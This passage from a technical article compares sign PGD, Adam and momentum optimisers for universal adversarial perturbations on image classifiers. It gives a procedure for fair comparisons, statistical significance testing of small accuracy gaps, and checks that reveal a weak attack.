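The results for L2 attacks are less clear. On MNIST, no L2 attack was much better than the rest, and rankings depended on the model. The ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a robust one. Sign-based steps beat normalised gradients in 21 of 42 comparisons under L2 budgets, so the geometric argument for normalised gradients doesn't reliably predict which attack works better. But four of the seven datasets have fewer than 60 features, and a sign step is much closer to the L2 optimum there than it can be on a large image.

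The benchmark also supports the suspicion that tanh weakened Adam in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The tanh change of variables did worse in all 86 comparisons where the difference was significant. The benchmark used tanh to enforce the valid pixel range rather than the budget, but the gradient shrinks near the limits in both cases.

More recent benchmarks do little to settle the question. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares PGD, but not Adam, with three versions of Frank-Wolfe, a method that needs no projection. In an L-infinity ball, Frank-Wolfe moves δ part of the way towards the corner given by the gradient's signs. The plain version reduced accuracy more than PGD on every model and dataset tested, and also more than a version with momentum. Tao and colleagues (2026) note that recent attacks on models combining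 images and text still optimise with PGD.

### What carries over to a shared perturbation

The loss and the step schedule should also matter in a universal attack, because it uses the same losses and the same ball. The problem with tanh should carry over too, and could be worse, because an unrepresentative mini-batch can push a pixel towards the wrong limit and tanh then slows its return.

Adam's speed matters most when a universal attack makes few updates. In the 80-update runs on 500 images, a faster optimiser could produce a clearly stronger δ. A run of 1,600 updates gives a slower optimiser more time to catch up, as Carlini and Wagner's result suggests. This could be one reason why Adam-based universal attacks outperform others most clearly when images are scarce.

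Per-image studies can't show how well Adam handles mini-batch noise, because attacking one image on an ordinary classifier involves no such noise. Adam's averages in that setting only combine gradients from different points along the optimisation path, so a per-image comparison could understate the benefit of momentum in a universal attack. A per-image comparison also can't include the occasional batches with very large gradients, on which sign PGD and Adam differ most.

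The closest per-image parallel is an attack on a randomised model. Uesato and colleagues attacked a defence that resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. They maximised the expected loss over these random changes, drawing a new one at every step:

maximise E[loss(r(x + δ), y)] over δ, where r is a random resizing and padding

Optimising a perturbation over random versions of one image has the same form as the universal objective, which uses different images. An earlier attack, which used a fixed set of 21 versions, had left the model with 36% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255. Stochastic gradient steps reduced accuracy to about 1%. Noisy gradients therefore needn't prevent a strong attack, but the experiment doesn't compare optimisers. The best perturbation also probably varies much less between resized copies of one photograph than between photographs of different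 objects.

Restarts help a per-image attack more than a universal one, because a per-image attack can keep the best start for each image, while a universal attack must use the same δ for all of them. Suppose each of two starts fools 60 of 100 images, and success on one is independent of success on the other. With both starts, a per-image attack fools about 84 images, but a universal attack still fools only 60. Restarts can therefore make up for an inconsistent optimiser much more easily in a per-image attack. If Gowal and colleagues are right that Adam is more consistent, that consistency could matter more for a universal perturbation.

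A restart on a single image also takes only about 200 gradient computations, and the attacker can skip images on which an earlier start succeeded. Restarting a universal attack with 20 passes over 10,000 images takes 200,000 gradient computations. Restarting a per-image attack across a test set of 10,000 images could take up to two million, so the universal attack doesn't need more computation overall, but each of its restarts usually gains less.

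Per-image and universal attacks are also usually tested on different models. Strong per-image attacks reduce an undefended model's accuracy to nearly zero, so researchers compare optimisers on defended models, where the results usually differ by a few points. Most universal results come from undefended models, and the budget on ImageNet is often 10/255 instead of 4/255. The loss is likely to be less linear under these conditions, so a ranking of optimisers from defended models may not hold.

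## How to run a fair comparison and recognise a weak attack

High accuracy under attack can result from a robust model or a weak attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-evaluated a defence that its designers had tested with only ten steps of PGD. On 100 test images, accuracy was 48% with ten steps and 0% with 100. Published rankings of sign PGD and Adam depend on the model, the loss and the step schedule, so they won't prevent such a mistake. To measure how robust a particular model is to universal perturbations, an evaluator should run both methods on it, with equal computation and equally careful tuning.

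### The procedure

1. Fix the loss (including any cap), the norm, the budget and the clipping of perturbed images to the valid pixel range.
2. Split the images into one set for computing δ, one for validation and one for testing.
3. Give every method the same starting δ, the same batches in the same order and the same projection.
4. Allow every method the same number of gradient evaluations.
5. Tune the step size and its schedule separately for each method, using the validation images.
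6. Repeat the best setting of each method with new random seeds and new subsets of images.
7. In every run, save δ after each pass and keep the one that leaves the lowest accuracy on the validation images.
8. Measure the perturbations from step 7 once on the test images.

On CIFAR-10, for example, the evaluator could use 5,000 training images to compute δ, another 5,000 for validation and all 10,000 test images for the final measurement. With batches of 125 and 40 passes, each run makes 1,600 updates and computes 200,000 image gradients. The evaluator must not tune on the test images, because when many settings are compared on the same images, the best result is partly due to chance. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training robust models, warns that repeated tuning can indirectly overfit the test data even with a proper validation split.

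Attacks limited to the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation, because some use restarts or inner loops. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counted every forward and backward pass when comparing 102 implementations of per-image attacks. It scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result found by any attack. For perturbations with a bounded L1 norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The weaker version used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of passes before searching smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet with a bounded L-infinity norm, two versions of Auto-PGD with different default losses scored 97% and 39%. Differences between programs can be far larger than differences between optimisers, so it is safest to compare optimisers within a single program and change only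 the update rule.

Step 7 matters because the last δ isn't always the best. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returns the last point of the search, even if an earlier one was misclassified. Against one defence, the attack found a misclassified point for 23% of the images but then returned one that was classified correctly. A universal attack can also end on a worse δ than it found earlier if its last few batches are unrepresentative.

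### Tuning each method

A list of step sizes that works well for one method can work badly for another. When *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* tuned several optimisers for training, its best step size for AdamW, a variant of Adam, was five times the best one for steps along the sign of the momentum. In that setting, gradient noise typically shortens Adam's steps to between 0.2 and 0.4 times the nominal step size. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, recommend a separate search range for each optimiser. They also check that the best value lies well inside the range, because if it lies at the edge, a better one may lie outside.

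For sign steps in an L-infinity ball, a reasonable first search covers six step sizes from 0.01ε to 3ε, each about three times the last. Adam's range can start a few times higher. For momentum ascent, the evaluator can first find the α that gives steps of similar average size and then search around it. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) calls this matching a useful calibration but no substitute for tuning. The schedule needs tuning too, because none of the attacks that ranked first in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues used a fixed step size. Trying each of the six values with two schedules, one constant and one that cuts the step size tenfold at half and three quarters of the run, gives 12 settings per method.

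Equal effort matters as much as the ranges. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers for training language models and found that fair tuning removed most of the reported advantages over AdamW. The rankings also often changed during training. An evaluator should therefore plot attacked accuracy against the number of gradient evaluations for each method to see whether one is stronger or only faster.

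With unlimited tuning, Adam should never do worse than sign PGD or momentum ascent, because it becomes sign PGD when both decay rates are zero and approximates momentum ascent when the constant c is very large. Choi and colleagues found that this kind of relationship predicted the results of their training experiments, and that changing the search ranges could reverse earlier rankings. A comparison of Adam with sign PGD therefore has to state which of Adam's settings the evaluator tuned and which kept their default values.

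### Tracing a gain to its cause

Adam differs from sign PGD in both momentum and scaling, so the comparison needs controls that change one thing at a time. Five methods are enough: momentum ascent, sign PGD, the sign of the momentum, Adam with β₁ = 0, and Adam. Every method with momentum should use the same decay rate, such as 0.9.

| Change of method | What the change tests |
|---|---|
| Momentum ascent to sign of the momentum | Normalisation, with equal steps for all coordinates |
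| Sign PGD to sign of the momentum | Momentum |
| Sign of the momentum to Adam | Per-coordinate scaling by past squared gradients |
| Adam with β₁ = 0 to Adam | Momentum when Adam's scaling is already present |

Suppose attacked accuracy is 15.5% with sign PGD, 13.2% with the sign of the momentum and 13.0% with Adam. Adam lowers accuracy by 2.5 points more than sign PGD does, but momentum alone accounts for 2.3 of those points. Without the momentum control, the evaluator might have credited the whole gain to Adam's scaling.

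Tuning five methods at 12 settings each takes 60 runs, and repeating each method's best setting five times takes another 25. At 200,000 image gradients per run, the 85 runs require 17 million gradients, about as many as 340 training passes over CIFAR-10.

A sixth method, Adam with β₁ = β₂, would help explain any gain from scaling. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) found that Adam with equal decay rates behaves very much like the sign of the momentum, and conjectured that Adam's main benefit is that β₂ can be set separately. In Orvieto and Gower's experiments, however, Adam outperformed the sign of the momentum and stayed close to its best performance even with equal rates. Both studies trained language models, so their findings may not hold for perturbations.

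In an L2 attack, PGD uses the normalised gradient instead of its sign, so Adam needs a comparable step length. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) divides Adam's direction by its L2 norm before each step, which makes α the length of the whole step. Normalising the direction doesn't remove the bias caused by ordinary rescaling, so the evaluator should also run Adam with the weighted projection.

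### The gap between 13.30% and 13.79%

Shafahi and colleagues reported an attacked accuracy of 13.30% for Adam and 13.79% for sign PGD on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. If a model classifies a share p of n perturbed images correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 0.340 points for Adam and 0.345 for sign PGD. If the two results came from separate samples of images, the standard error of the gap would be

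√(0.340² + 0.345²) = 0.48 points

The 0.49-point gap is about one standard error. Two equally strong perturbations would produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time.

But both perturbations face the same test images, and some images are easier to disrupt than others. A paired test removes this shared variation by considering only the images on which the two results differ. Let b be the number that the model classifies correctly only under sign PGD's perturbation, and c the number it classifies correctly only under Adam's. Then b − c = 1,379 − 1,330 = 49, and the standard error of the gap is

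√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test over the unpaired test. The McNemar statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The published totals don't determine b + c, but the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Images on which the results differ | Standard error of the gap | McNemar statistic | p-value |
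|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.14 points | 11.5 | 0.0007 |
| 1,001 | 0.32 points | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| 2,343 | 0.48 points | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if success under the two perturbations were unrelated, and it matches the unpaired calculation. Two attacks on the same model probably fail on many of the same images, so the true number is likely to be lower. If that number is below 600, the gap is significant.

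A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two attacks are equally strong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of gastrointestinal images, tests equivalence separately, against a margin set in advance as the largest difference that wouldn't matter. If the margin here is one point, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie between −1 and +1 to show equivalence. The unpaired interval runs from −0.31 to 1.29, so it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. With 201 differing images, the paired interval runs from 0.26 to 0.72, so Adam's perturbation would be stronger, but by less than the margin.

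Smaller test sets make both conclusions harder to reach. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), two classifiers truly differ by two points. With 500 test examples, McNemar's test detects the difference only about 25% of the time, and the gaps that do reach significance are on average 1.9 times too large. With 2,000 examples, it detects the difference almost 80% of the time.

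### Variation between runs

The paired and unpaired tests both treat the two perturbations as fixed. They can show that one δ from Adam is stronger than one δ from sign PGD, but optimising with another seed or on another 5,000 images would give two new perturbations and perhaps the opposite result. Adding test images doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

Suppose repeated runs of each method vary with a standard deviation of one point. Two equally good methods, run once each, would then differ by at least 0.49 points about 73% of the time. The evaluator would need about 34 independent runs of each method to reduce the standard error of the difference between their averages to 0.245 points, half of 0.49.

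Using the same seeds and subsets for both methods can reduce this number, because some of the variation then affects both methods equally and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one attacked accuracy from the other for each seed. With five seeds, the average difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that data sampling, initialisation and the choice of settings markedly affect results. Ideally the evaluator would retune every method for each new subset, but that would multiply the computation. The paper also found that an estimate needing only about a fiftieth of the computation comes closer to the ideal one when it varies more sources of randomness. So each repeat should change the images, the starting δ and the batch order together.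 If the results then vary a lot, the evaluator can change only the images to see how much of the variation comes from them.

### Signs of a weak attack

If the loss is still rising at the end of a run, the search is unfinished. Pintor and colleagues take the best loss so far at each step and flag a run if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. A universal attack with 1,600 updates needs a longer window, such as the last 160, and a fixed set of images for measuring the loss. For example, if the loss rises from 0.3 to 5.3 during the run and 0.2 of that comes in the last 160 updates, the window accounts for 4% of the improvement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack doesn't become more successful.

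If many coordinates of δ are far from the L-infinity boundary, the steps may have been too short or kept cancelling. This doesn't prove that the attack is weak, but the evaluator can easily check by replacing δ with ε · sign(δ), which moves every nonzero coordinate to its nearest limit, and measuring the result on the validation images. If the attack becomes stronger, the optimiser left useful perturbation budget unused.

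An attack that is strong on its own training images but weak on held-out ones has probably overfitted. To check, the evaluator can double the number of training images while keeping the number of updates the same. If held-out accuracy under attack falls, the original attack was trained on too few images. The validation results from each pass can also show whether δ was best halfway through the run and overfitted afterwards.

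Carlini and colleagues warn that attack settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude. If results vary widely with the step size, the evaluator should first repeat one setting with several seeds, because a difference no larger than the variation between seeds is little evidence that the step size matters. A larger difference suggests that the search hasn't found a good setting, or that a fixed step is making the attack cycle. The evaluator should then try more closely spaced step sizes around the best one and at least one schedule that shrinks the step.

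An attack should also get no weaker as the budget grows, because any δ allowed at ε = 8 is allowed at ε = 10. If a run at ε = 10 does worse than the δ found at ε = 8, the larger run failed, and starting it from the smaller run's δ is a simple fix. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, over a range wide enough for a per-image attack to succeed on every image. They also advise confirming that a very large budget reduces accuracy to that of random guessing. Half the pixel range is enough for per-image attacks, because it can turn any image solid grey. A universal perturbation needs the full range, where adding 255 to every value turns every image white after clipping. The model then gives all images the same label, so accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes is exactly 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy above 10% at the full budget has a fault.

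The same plot shows whether a conclusion holds at more than one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of per-image attacks. Changing the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 moved 17 defences by at least five places.

Two further checks take almost no extra effort. The optimised δ should be more effective than both random noise of the same norm and a δ transferred from a similar model. If the transferred δ is stronger, the white-box attack missed a better solution within the same budget, possibly because the model's gradients are misleading.

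### Reporting the stronger attack

Any attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If one tuned attack leaves the model with 30% accuracy and another leaves it with 18%, its worst-case accuracy is at most 18%, apart from sampling error. Reporting 30%, or the average of 24%, would overstate the model's robustness. The evaluator should choose the stronger attack on the validation images and report its result on the test images. Choosing the lower of two test results would make the attack look slightly too strong, by about 0.2 percentage points if the attacks are equally strong and their results have independent errors with a standard error of 0.34 points each.

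Per-image evaluations often count an image as misclassified if any of several attacks succeeds on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this, and Scionis and colleagues build their combined attacks the same way. For universal perturbations, this method would measure a different threat, because the attacker could choose which pattern to apply to each image.

Close agreement between sign PGD and Adam is only weak evidence that both are near the optimum. They share a loss, a gradient and a projection, so misleading gradients can make both fail. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on several nearly identical attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated 13 defences, usually by first constructing a better loss, then choosing how to optimise it, and repeating both steps as understanding of the defence improved. If computation remains after tuning both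 optimisers, an evaluator should try a different loss before adding another optimiser.
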